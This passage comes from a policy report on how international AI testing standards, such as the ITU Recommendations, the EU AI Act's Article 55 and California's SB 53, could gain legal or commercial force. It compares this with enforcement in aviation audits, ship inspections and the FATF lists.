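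The ITU names four editors for F.748.44: Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu. Its project record for F.748.77 names seven editors and lists the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI and an IEEE group among the bodies the drafters were to liaise with. Neither entry gives the editors' employers, and both leave the space for supporting members blank. A government deciding whether to trust the tests would have to find out elsewhere which organisations paid for the work.

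Stokel-Walker reports that CAICT leads the ITU's push on AI evaluation, and that backers are turning F.748.44 into a testing system they describe as global public infrastructure. An international initiative to develop the system further began at the July 2026 summit.

CAICT has also published its own AI Safety Benchmark, which Wong and Fedasiuk describe. Its "content safety" category includes "sensitive politics", meaning subjects such as territorial sovereignty and major national policies. F.748.44's contents list has no such heading. But a standard this general leaves much to whoever writes the questions, who could test "knowledge" with physics or with a government's preferred version of history. Foreign users of the system would need to see the questions as well as the standard.

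No regulator is publicly known to require testing under either Recommendation, and no leading Western developer is known to report results under them. The initiative could change that, most plausibly through purchasing rules or regulators that want a ready-made test. So far the ITU has agreed on two texts about testing AI, which is much easier than getting the developers of the strongest models to use them.

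### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU also opened a more political forum, the AI for Good Global Commission, in July 2026. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's secretary-general, is vice-chair. Stokel-Walker describes the commission's mandate as practical rather than regulatory, with the aims of expanding access to AI, building trust and narrowing digital divides.

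IT Edge News' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists the Commission's 44 founding members, who include senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. OpenAI and Meta are not listed. Only eight national governments are represented, including Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore but not the United States or China. The Commission could give developers and smaller states a place to discuss testing, but it lacks the two governments whose agreement would matter most for a common method.

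It also lacks civil society. In ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation in the AI for Good Global* (2026), more than 45 organisations and experts asked the ITU for strong representation of civil society and academia. If the Commission ever takes up testing, academic evaluators have a particular claim to a seat because they have less commercial interest in the results than the companies on the list.

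The ITU modelled the Commission on its Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010 to promote internet access. About a quarter of the world's population is still offline, which suggests that an advisory group can do little about a problem that needs money and national policy. The figure is weak evidence against the Broadband Commission itself, because nobody knows how many people would be online without it.

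At the same summit Tomas Lamanauskas, then the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said that genuinely binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate, in Stokel-Walker's paraphrase. He said that left "national frameworks applied globally", along with company policies that reach users wherever they live. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, was more hopeful despite the deadlock and called standards the most practical entry point for cooperation. He may be right, but the ITU writes standards, so its officials have an obvious interest in saying so.

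### Washington, Beijing and the 2026 conference

In 2022 the United States joined Canada in one of the proposals that led to Resolution 214, the ITU's main political text on AI, but by 2026 it wanted to rewrite that text. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a commentary by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, a US proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics.

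In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Borenstein's Associated Press report *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). He announced in the same speech that his government would call the technology super intelligence, according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026).

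A ban on governance work would not necessarily stop the ITU from writing test methods. A translation benchmark could count as purely technical. A test of whether a model helps people build weapons would be more likely to fall under the ban, because its main use is to inform decisions about what developers may release. The American proposal was therefore a greater threat to the tests needed for frontier safety than to the kind the ITU already does.

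China takes the opposite approach to UN bodies. It has put forward a series of international AI initiatives since 2023, and Wong and Fedasiuk say it has gained ground among developing countries by presenting itself as a provider of public goods. Its industry minister, Li Lecheng, opened a session at the July summit by calling for openness and inclusiveness in building a global industry. China, India and Viet Nam submitted a joint proposal on Resolution 214, and Rutkowski considered the proposal modest.

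The resolution went to the ITU's plenipotentiary conference, its highest decision-making body, which met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU restricted access to the provisional text, so the public cannot yet tell how much of the American proposal it includes.

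The published priorities still use the term "AI". *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that governments agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient communications technology, and help developing countries build AI skills. This gives the ITU grounds to continue its standards work over the next four years. The summary does not mention tests for the most capable models or their dangerous capabilities.

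## How a voluntary standard becomes a legal or commercial duty

A company may have little choice about following a standard, even if the body that wrote it treats it as optional. Britain's national wiring standard, BS 7671, is not a law, for example, but an electrician who ignored it would struggle to find customers or insurance. The pressure to comply comes from legislatures, customers, courts, insurers and foreign governments.

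### Citation in a law

A law can make a standard binding by citing it with either a dated or an undated reference. A dated reference names one edition, so a later revision has no legal effect until lawmakers update the reference. An undated reference points to the current edition, so a standards committee can change legal duties without a vote in parliament. Neither suits AI tests well. A benchmark can become too easy within months, so a dated reference might soon oblige developers to run an obsolete test. An undated reference would leave future changes to a committee that may include experts from the companies the law covers.

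### The presumption of conformity in the European Union

EU product law usually sets a general requirement, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to standards that remain formally optional. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the procedure:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard for particular legal requirements.
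2. A committee drafts it. For AI this is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards institutes. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished text matches the law.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

After the last step, the law presumes that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

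If a company that sells software for screening job applicants follows the cited standard on risk management, a regulator with doubts must show that the product breaks the law anyway. A competitor may legally design its own procedure, but it then has to persuade the regulator that the procedure is good enough. Most companies would probably pay for the standard to avoid that argument. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, for *European AI Standards*, which calls harmonised standards (the EU's term for standards written at the Commission's request) the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the EU's AI Act.

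CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July the first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 describes how a company should run itself and contains no method for testing a model.

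An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. The Commission prefers international standards, but it judged that this one's goals and definitions differed from the Act's, so it asked for a new text. An international body that wants European law to cite its test method would therefore need to write the method with the law's requirements in mind.

### Buyers, courts and insurers

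Governments can make any voluntary standard binding on their suppliers, not only ITU Recommendations, by requiring it in purchasing contracts. *Harmonised AI standards to reduce fragmented global rules* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), urges governments to use AI standards in public procurement. The ICC represents businesses and wants those standards to be "market-driven", so it has an interest in who writes them. Private buyers can also write standards into their contracts. A bank could require its AI supplier to pass a security test each year and cancel the contract if the supplier failed. This works quickly, but it affects only suppliers who want that buyer's business.

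Courts can use a published standard to judge negligence. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, an injured person usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and the court can compare the defendant's conduct with the standard. Compliance is helpful evidence but not a complete defence. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have been warned about if they had had working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

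By the same reasoning, an AI developer that skipped a widely used test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons might find the omission hard to defend in court after an attack. A developer that ran the test could still lose the lawsuit if it knew the test was weak. A victim suing over a skipped test would also have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have prevented the harm, which could be very difficult.

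Before anyone is hurt, insurers can refuse cover to a company that does not meet a standard, or charge it more. They do this with fire alarms because they have decades of data on fires. Frontier AI has no comparable record linking test results to losses, so an insurer would have little basis for adjusting premiums. No court or insurer is publicly known to have relied on a standard for testing frontier models.

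### Trade law and the Peruvian sardines

Trade law can put pressure on governments to use international standards. Article 2.4 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base binding product regulations on relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, even if the standards are only nearly complete. A member is excused if the standard is unsuitable for achieving a legitimate objective, such as national security or human health and safety. Article 2.5 adds an incentive to follow the standard. If a regulation does so and pursues one of the objectives listed in the agreement, WTO judges presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, although a complaining state can try to prove otherwise.

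The 2002 ruling in *EC-Sardines* showed how much force this could give a voluntary standard. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" on tinned fish for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in European waters. Peru tinned a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, allowed sellers to call the Pacific fish sardines if they added a qualifier such as the country or species.

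Peru complained to the WTO and won. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, held that a regulation could not be based on the Codex standard and also contradict it. The duty applied even though the regulation was older than the WTO. The Appellate Body required Peru to prove that the Codex standard would serve Europe's aims, including clear information for shoppers. Peru did so, and the EU changed its rule in 2003. Codex had no power to enforce its standard, but Peru could rely on it in a WTO dispute.

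### Tuna and the problem of invitation-only clubs

Ten years later, *US-Tuna II* settled which bodies can produce an international standard for this purpose. The United States restricted the label "dolphin-safe" on tinned tuna. Mexico's fleet caught tuna by chasing and encircling the dolphins that swim above them. It did so under an international agreement that limited harm to dolphins and had its own definition of "dolphin-safe". Mexico argued that Article 2.4 obliged the United States to use that definition.

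The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in May 2012, because the dolphin agreement was not an international standardizing body. Membership of such a body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, without discrimination and at every stage of a standard's development. A new country could join the dolphin agreement only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The Appellate Body answered that this would be true only if a country were invited automatically once it expressed interest, which Mexico had not shown. The United States won this point but lost the case on discrimination.

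In other respects, the ruling made it easier for small bodies to qualify. A standardizing body does not have to be a formal organisation, standards need not be its main work, and developing a single standard can be enough. It does need WTO members to recognise its work on standards, and wide participation is good evidence of that recognition. A network of government AI laboratories could therefore qualify if its membership were open to all.

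This test of openness is demanding. A trade-law blog post, *Tuna* (2012), points out that the WTO itself would fail it, because a state cannot join just by expressing interest.

Suppose six governments, including the United States and China, agreed on a method for testing whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, and admitted other states only by unanimous invitation. Their method would almost certainly fail the *Tuna II* test, so no other WTO member would have to base its regulations on it, and the six could not claim the Article 2.5 presumption for their own regulations. Opening the group after the method was finished would not help, because the group has to be open during drafting too.

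The six could still write the method into their own laws, subject to the general rule against unnecessary trade barriers. They could also take a draft to ISO or the ITU and let other countries amend it there. But if the committee simply approved a finished text, other states could object that they had not had the "meaningful opportunities to contribute" that WTO members have agreed on. Wider participation might also be a problem for a test whose details could help someone make a weapon.

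The ITU's existing Recommendations on AI models would more plausibly qualify as international standards, because the ITU is open to nearly every state. A government that regulated model testing might have to explain why it had not used them. It could reasonably answer that a benchmark of general performance is an ineffective way to look for dangerous capabilities.

### Why trade law does little for AI models

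All of this depends on the agreement applying to AI, and it covers only goods and the ways of producing them. A note to its definition of a standard acknowledges that ISO and the IEC also write standards for services, which the agreement leaves out. Most customers use a frontier model over the internet while it runs on computers the developer owns or rents, which looks much more like a service than a good.

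The WTO's agreement on services imposes a weaker duty. Where a state has made commitments in a service sector, judges examining its technical standards must take account of relevant international standards that the state applies, so an exporter gets little help against a government that has ignored the international standard. The stronger duty could apply to AI inside a physical product, such as a car or a medical scanner. A model that customers download and run themselves is harder to classify as a good or a service.

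Enforcement is also weak. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked the members it needs to hear a case since December 2019, so a government that loses a first ruling can stall by appealing. In 2020 the Office of the US Trade Representative accused the Appellate Body of misreading WTO agreements and "persistent overreaching". Trade law is probably the weakest of these routes for frontier AI, and the United States, which has the most advanced developers, is among the countries least likely to accept an adverse ruling.

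### The EU's duty to test the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this, they must attack the models to find weaknesses and document the results. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

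Article 55 gives developers three ways to show that they comply:

| What the developer follows | Legal effect | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | No |
| The code of practice | Developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | Yes |
| Its own method | Developer must show that the method is adequate, and the Commission assesses it | Yes |

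The EU AI Act calls for standardised protocols, but no harmonised standard sets them. Article 40 lets the Commission request standards for general-purpose models, but the current work covers only "high-risk" systems, a separate category that includes tools for hiring and policing. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission wanted to try out the code of practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

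A developer can refuse to sign the voluntary code and still sell in Europe. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The underlying duty applies either way, so a company that refuses has to justify its own method to the Commission. This puts pressure on developers to follow the code, though less than a harmonised standard does.

Once a company has signed, the code looks much like a law. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, analyses the commitment on who inside a company must manage systemic risk. It interprets the code's wording, context and purpose much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, and applies general principles of EU law. It includes a detailed checklist of what companies should do.

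In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left Article 55 unchanged but removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether the code covers the relevant duties and publishes its view. According to the amendment's preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A developer that signs therefore has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still find a breach.

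The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

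### California's duty to explain

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies much less on standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. As signed, its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a safety framework describing how it "has incorporated national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (Governor of California, 2025).

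The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* is worded slightly differently, with the company describing how it "approaches" incorporating the standards. Neither version names a standard or requires anyone to adopt one. A company could apparently comply by explaining that it found the existing standards unsuitable, though it would have to do so publicly.

The law also requires a company to follow the framework it has published. If a developer promises to test every new model by a particular international method and then skips the test, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary standard can thus become binding on a company that promises to follow it. But a company that promises less takes on less legal risk, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, although pressure from customers, journalists and competitors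 may discourage this.

National rules could also replace SB 53. When Newsom signed it, he wrote that California would need to align its policy if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). If federal law cited a test method, that method could then replace the choices companies now make.

### Do voluntary standards replace regulation?

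Critics of voluntary standards worry that governments will treat them as a substitute for law. A government can cite a committee's ongoing work as a reason to put off harder decisions, while companies help write the rules that will later apply to them. Defenders reply that a legislature can't write a good test for biological or cyber capabilities by itself, and needs finished technical work to cite when it does pass a law.

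The EU's experience supports both sides. The Commission requested its first AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to a document from the Council of the EU. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final formal vote on a delayed draft if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this exceptional and temporary, and said comments from the consultation would go into the next version.

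The July 2026 amendment postponed many high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Its stated reasons included the delay in standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Companies did not yet have to meet duties already in law, partly because optional documents were unfinished, which is close to what the critics fear, even if nobody planned it.

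Critics have also questioned who drafts the standards. After questions to the Commission about transparency and the range of experts on the AI committee, a complaint went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for improvements (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters because a cited standard largely determines what counts as obeying the law, and large companies can most easily pay people to attend years of meetings.

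Article 55 avoided the delay because it did not depend on a standard. Its duty to evaluate models took effect in August 2025, and companies can follow the code of practice or use their own methods until a harmonised standard arrives. The standard can then make the duty more precise. The defenders' argument is much stronger for a law like this than for one that waits until the standards are ready.

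There is also a case for waiting before giving AI tests legal force. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes AI evaluation as an immature science and quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Changing the wording of a prompt can noticeably alter a score. If the EU gave a presumption of conformity to such a test, a developer could pass it with a dangerous model, and regulators would have to prove that the result was wrong. A code that lets the Commission investigate companies even when they follow it is less convenient for them, but it is safer until the tests improve.

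## Enforcement by audit, publicity and loss of market access

A bad report on a country's aviation authority can cost its airlines a lot of business. People call the whole process "enforcement", a word that covers four different activities:

- Monitoring means finding out whether a state follows the rules, for example by sending auditors.
- Publicity means telling other governments, travellers or investors what the monitors found.
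- The international body can impose a penalty itself, such as suspending a state's vote.
- Other states can impose a penalty under their own laws, such as refusing to let an airline land.

ICAO mostly monitors and publicises. Governments with large markets impose most of the penalties, and they do much the same in shipping and banking.

| Scheme | Who judges | Whom they judge | Cost of a bad result |
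|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO safety audits | ICAO's auditors | Governments that oversee aviation | A low public score, or a warning to all member states |
| US country ratings | The FAA | Governments that oversee airlines | No new flights to the United States |
| EU air safety list | The European Commission | Airlines, or every airline from a state | A ban on flying in the EU |
| Port inspections | The port's maritime authority | Individual ships | Detention in port |
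| Financial Action Task Force lists | A group of governments | Governments that police illicit money | Extra checks by foreign banks, or worse |

### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after a rise in accidents. Its auditors examine whether a government can supervise its aviation industry, using a standard set of "protocol questions". The edition used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Each question belongs to one of eight subject areas, such as pilot licensing or accident investigation, and to one of eight "critical elements" that ICAO considers the building blocks of safety oversight.

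If a state cannot produce enough evidence that it complies, the auditors mark the question "not satisfactory". The state's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory. Questions about aircraft design, for example, do not apply to a country that designs no aircraft. If 700 questions apply to that country and the auditors mark 490 of them satisfactory, it scores 70 per cent.

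Every question has the same weight, so a missing procedure for amending regulations can lower the score as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO partly corrects for this with a separate score for "priority" questions, which cover matters that significantly affect operational safety. A state's score rises only after the state fixes the problem and ICAO verifies the evidence. ICAO can check a new law or procedure from its headquarters, but many practical changes require a visit.

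For the worst failures, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and sends the technical details to all member states, which can decide whether to act. Such a concern means that a government is not supervising its airlines or airports well enough. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, a public website where anyone can compare countries' scores, cautions that it does not necessarily mean a particular airline or airport is unsafe.

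### The results from 2022 to 2024

The average score for the 159 states that ICAO had examined under its current approach rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024. A Council paper to the next Assembly, ICAO (2025), gives 67.71 per cent for the same date, so the decimal places mean little. The differences among the eight elements are more informative.

| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
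|---|---|---|
| Aviation legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| State institutions and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 |

States have become much better at qualifying their staff, but their score for the last element, resolving the safety problems those staff find, rose by only two points in ten years. At 57.14 per cent, it is the lowest score of any element. About 40 per cent of states had no working procedure for imposing increasingly tough penalties, such as fines and suspensions, on airlines that left known faults uncorrected. Many governments therefore struggle to make their airlines correct faults, a difficulty ICAO also has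 with governments.

ICAO also depends on states to let its auditors in. It completed 97 activities in the three years, including audits, follow-up visits and workshops, and postponed ten at states' request. In its separate programme of security audits, states asked to postpone about 30 per cent. Many requests came so late that ICAO had no time to prepare an audit of another country instead. Six states, including Somalia, Yemen and Tuvalu, have never had a safety audit.

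During the same period ICAO identified eleven significant safety concerns, and states resolved five. At the end of 2024, nine remained open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

### Do the audits make flying safer?

ICAO analysed the programme's effect for its 25th anniversary. It took the lowest annual rate of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1999 and applied it to the traffic of later years to project the number of fatal accidents. The actual number was lower than the projection and was falling.

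This is weak evidence that the audits improved safety. The comparison has no control group, and aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training all improved over the same years. ICAO credits technology and other safety measures as well as its programme. The projection assumes that without any of these the accident rate would never have fallen below its previous best, which is hard to believe because the industry had been getting safer for decades.

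ICAO also compared successive audits of the same states. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. ICAO took the overall average gain of 4.94 points as a sign of the programme's positive effect, although about 44 per cent of the scores fell. ICAO also chooses whom to audit partly by risk, and a state that scores unusually badly in one audit will often do somewhat better in the next, even if the audits have no effect.

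Independent research offers a little more support. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used negative binomial regression, which suits counts of rare events, and found a relationship between states' compliance with ICAO standards and aviation fatalities. Fatality rates were also associated with a country's GDP and population. Richer countries can afford both better regulators and newer aircraft, so the study cannot show that compliance itself saved lives.

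### Auditing the United States

In July 2024 ICAO sent 12 auditors from 10 countries to the United States for two weeks, according to The Express Tribune. It had last audited the country in 2007, and 17 years is a long gap for a programme described as continuous monitoring. *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) reports that the United States scored 91 out of 100 in the 2007 audit, against a world average of 56.

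The Air Current reported from an internal FAA meeting that the auditors had found no significant safety concerns. This was welcome news for an agency under criticism for its oversight of Boeing and a shortage of air traffic controllers. Avoiding such a finding is easy, however, since only six states had an open concern at the end of that year.

US officials described being audited in ICAO's *USOAP Audit of the United States*, a presentation for other governments. They had started preparing in January 2023, held mock audits and looked for weaknesses to fix in advance. They complained that the auditors had only nine working days on site, coordinated poorly and could not settle disagreements during the visit. The presentation gives the 2007 score but no new one.

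If a country as large as the United States needs 18 months to prepare, a small authority must find the process very burdensome. A state can fix real faults while preparing, but some of the effort probably goes into presenting evidence well, and a state that is good at this may score better than its oversight deserves.

### The FAA's country ratings

The FAA has assessed foreign aviation authorities since 1992 and published the results since 1994. The assessments cover countries whose airlines fly or want to fly to the United States, or want to put a US airline's code on their flights. According to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), Category 1 means that the authority meets ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means that it does not. The page also lists eight elements that closely match ICAO's.

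An FAA official told the Flight Safety Foundation that the United States has no direct authority over foreign airlines or their home countries. The United States does control access to its own airports. Under a Category 2 rating, airlines that already serve the United States can keep flying there under closer surveillance but cannot add flights, and US airlines must suspend code-sharing with them. The rating therefore punishes even safe airlines for their government's failings.

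That gives airlines a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator. After an FAA audit in October 2023, the Bahamas passed two aviation laws that resolved many of the findings, according to ZNS Bahamas. The Dominican Republic had 68 findings to address but kept its Category 1 rating in August 2024, according to DR1's *DR passes US FAA audit for Category 1* (2024).

Mexico is now under similar pressure. An audit found 21 gaps, and if Mexico doesn't fix them by December 2026, its airlines could lose the right to add US flights, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). Mexico keeps its Category 1 rating in the meantime, and a final ruling is due in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026). India, whose rating protects Air India's US routes, was due for a five-day review in November, according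 to IANS's *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week* (2026).

When the programme began, the FAA found two-thirds of the authorities it assessed deficient. By 2024, 78 countries were in Category 1 and only five in Category 2, according to Broderick's *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program*. These figures overstate the improvement, because since 2013 the FAA has removed countries that have had no flights or code-shares with the United States for four years and little contact with the agency. Some weak authorities have probably left the list without improving.

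### What a downgrade costs

Mexico's previous downgrade lasted from May 2021 to September 2023. The head of the country's air transport chamber told Skift (2023) that it had cost national airlines more than $1 billion, though she represented an industry that wanted the downgrade lifted. Courthouse News quoted an estimate that Mexican airlines' share of the US–Mexico market had fallen from about 35 per cent to 16–18 per cent.

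The pandemic makes such figures hard to interpret. Aviación al Día's *Mexican airlines lost US460 million* (2022) gives Mexican airlines' share of all the country's international traffic as 31.8 per cent in 2019, 22.3 per cent in 2021 and 24.6 per cent in early 2022. The figures appear to cover January to April of each year. If so, most of the fall came before the downgrade, and the share rose slightly afterwards, though it might have risen faster without the restrictions.

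*The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) gives a more careful estimate. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, with data from 1994 to 2018, to test whether passenger numbers in six countries changed more after an FAA downgrade than those in twelve other countries. They then put the result into a model of Malaysia's economy to estimate the effect of the FAA's 2019 downgrade of the country. They calculated a loss of 722.5 million ringgit, roughly 0.05 per cent of Malaysia's annual output.

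The figure is best treated as a rough simulation. The data cover passengers on all airlines, so they cannot show how many travellers switched from a local airline to a foreign one. To estimate the effect on Malaysian carriers, the study multiplied the total by those carriers' market share of about 80 per cent, although a downgrade should hurt local airlines much more than their foreign competitors. The comparison group also includes the United States, which the FAA does not rate.

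### The EU's list of banned airlines

The European Union goes further than the FAA and bans unsafe airlines outright. It created its list of banned airlines after a Flash Airlines jet crashed off Egypt in January 2004 and killed 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline over safety concerns, but France had not. Under a 2005 regulation, the European Commission now decides which airlines to ban across the EU, with advice from national experts, and anyone who sells a ticket must tell the passenger which airline will operate the flight.

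As of June 2025, the EU's list banned 169 airlines. The Commission had banned 142 of them because 17 states failed to oversee their airlines properly, and another 22 were Russian. It had judged only five individually. Like the FAA, the EU therefore mostly judges governments, but it can exempt an airline that shows it is safe.

The FAA downgraded the Philippines at the start of 2008, and the EU banned the country's airlines in 2010. A 2015 study by Manuela and Vera, summarised by Sarmidi and colleagues, found that the FAA's decision had little effect on Philippine aviation, while the EU's ban was followed by significant falls in tourist arrivals and spending. It estimated the airlines' short-term loss at about $13.7 million. But in a study of one country, the effects of a ban can be hard to separate from those of other events, such as the hostage crisis in Manila in August 2010, in which eight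 tourists from Hong Kong died.

Publicity can spread the damage well beyond Europe. After the EU banned Indonesian airlines in 2007, Japanese travel groups cancelled trips, although the ban had no force in Japan. Garuda, Indonesia's national airline, lost at least $9 million, according to research that Sarmidi and colleagues cite.

Regulators share information, but one large market's decision does not automatically lead others to follow. The European Commission reviewed Thailand in December 2015, days after the FAA had downgraded it, and banned none of its airlines. Sarmidi and colleagues suggest that other regulators generally follow an FAA downgrade, but they wrongly give Thailand as an example of an EU ban.

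### Inspecting ships in port

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, sets safety and pollution standards but has no inspectors to board ships. The state where a ship is registered is supposed to enforce those standards. Shipowners can choose almost any country's register, and some registers compete by being cheap and undemanding.

Port states can compensate for weak enforcement by the flag states where ships are registered. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, European governments agreed on a common inspection system in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982. Inspectors board foreign ships in port and can detain a dangerous one until its owner repairs it. The port authorities publish detentions and rank flags on white, grey and black lists. Ships under a blacklisted flag face more inspections, which gives owners a reason to register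 elsewhere, and a ship that is repeatedly detained can lose access to the region's ports.

Port inspectors give ships from countries that have not signed a treaty no more favourable treatment than other ships, so a country cannot exempt its ships from the treaty's standards by refusing to sign. The rule is stricter in this respect than ICAO's system of notified differences, and it works because ships need access to ports.

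Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and estimated that an inspection reduced the number of deficiencies at a ship's next inspection by 63 per cent. The estimate covers only ships that came back, and owners of the worst ships may have sent them elsewhere or scrapped them. A crew may also fix the recorded deficiencies without maintaining the rest of the ship any better, and fewer deficiencies do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

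### The Financial Action Task Force

The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 to fight drug money laundering. It began with 16 members and issued forty recommendations in 1990. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it added recommendations against financing terrorism. The FATF has no founding treaty and its recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to following them.

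FATF and its regional partners send experts to assess each country's laws and how well they work in practice. In June 2000 FATF published its first list of uncooperative jurisdictions, which named 15. It now has two lists. The "grey list" contains countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under an action plan. FATF asks its members to require extra checks on transactions with countries on the "black list" and, in the most serious cases, to take countermeasures such as restricting financial ties. In 2025 the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

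Many banks apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, although FATF does not ask them to. They do so because they fear fines from their own regulators and use the list as an easy guide to risk. The checks make payments slower and borrowing more expensive.

Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, examined whether that pressure changes laws. She tracked when countries made financing terrorism a crime in the way FATF required, and found that listed countries were more likely to do so than unlisted ones. She argues that banks and investors react to the list, which pushes governments that compete for capital to change their laws. The market's effect is hard to isolate, mainly because FATF does not list countries at random and also gives listed countries deadlines, detailed plans and diplomatic attention.

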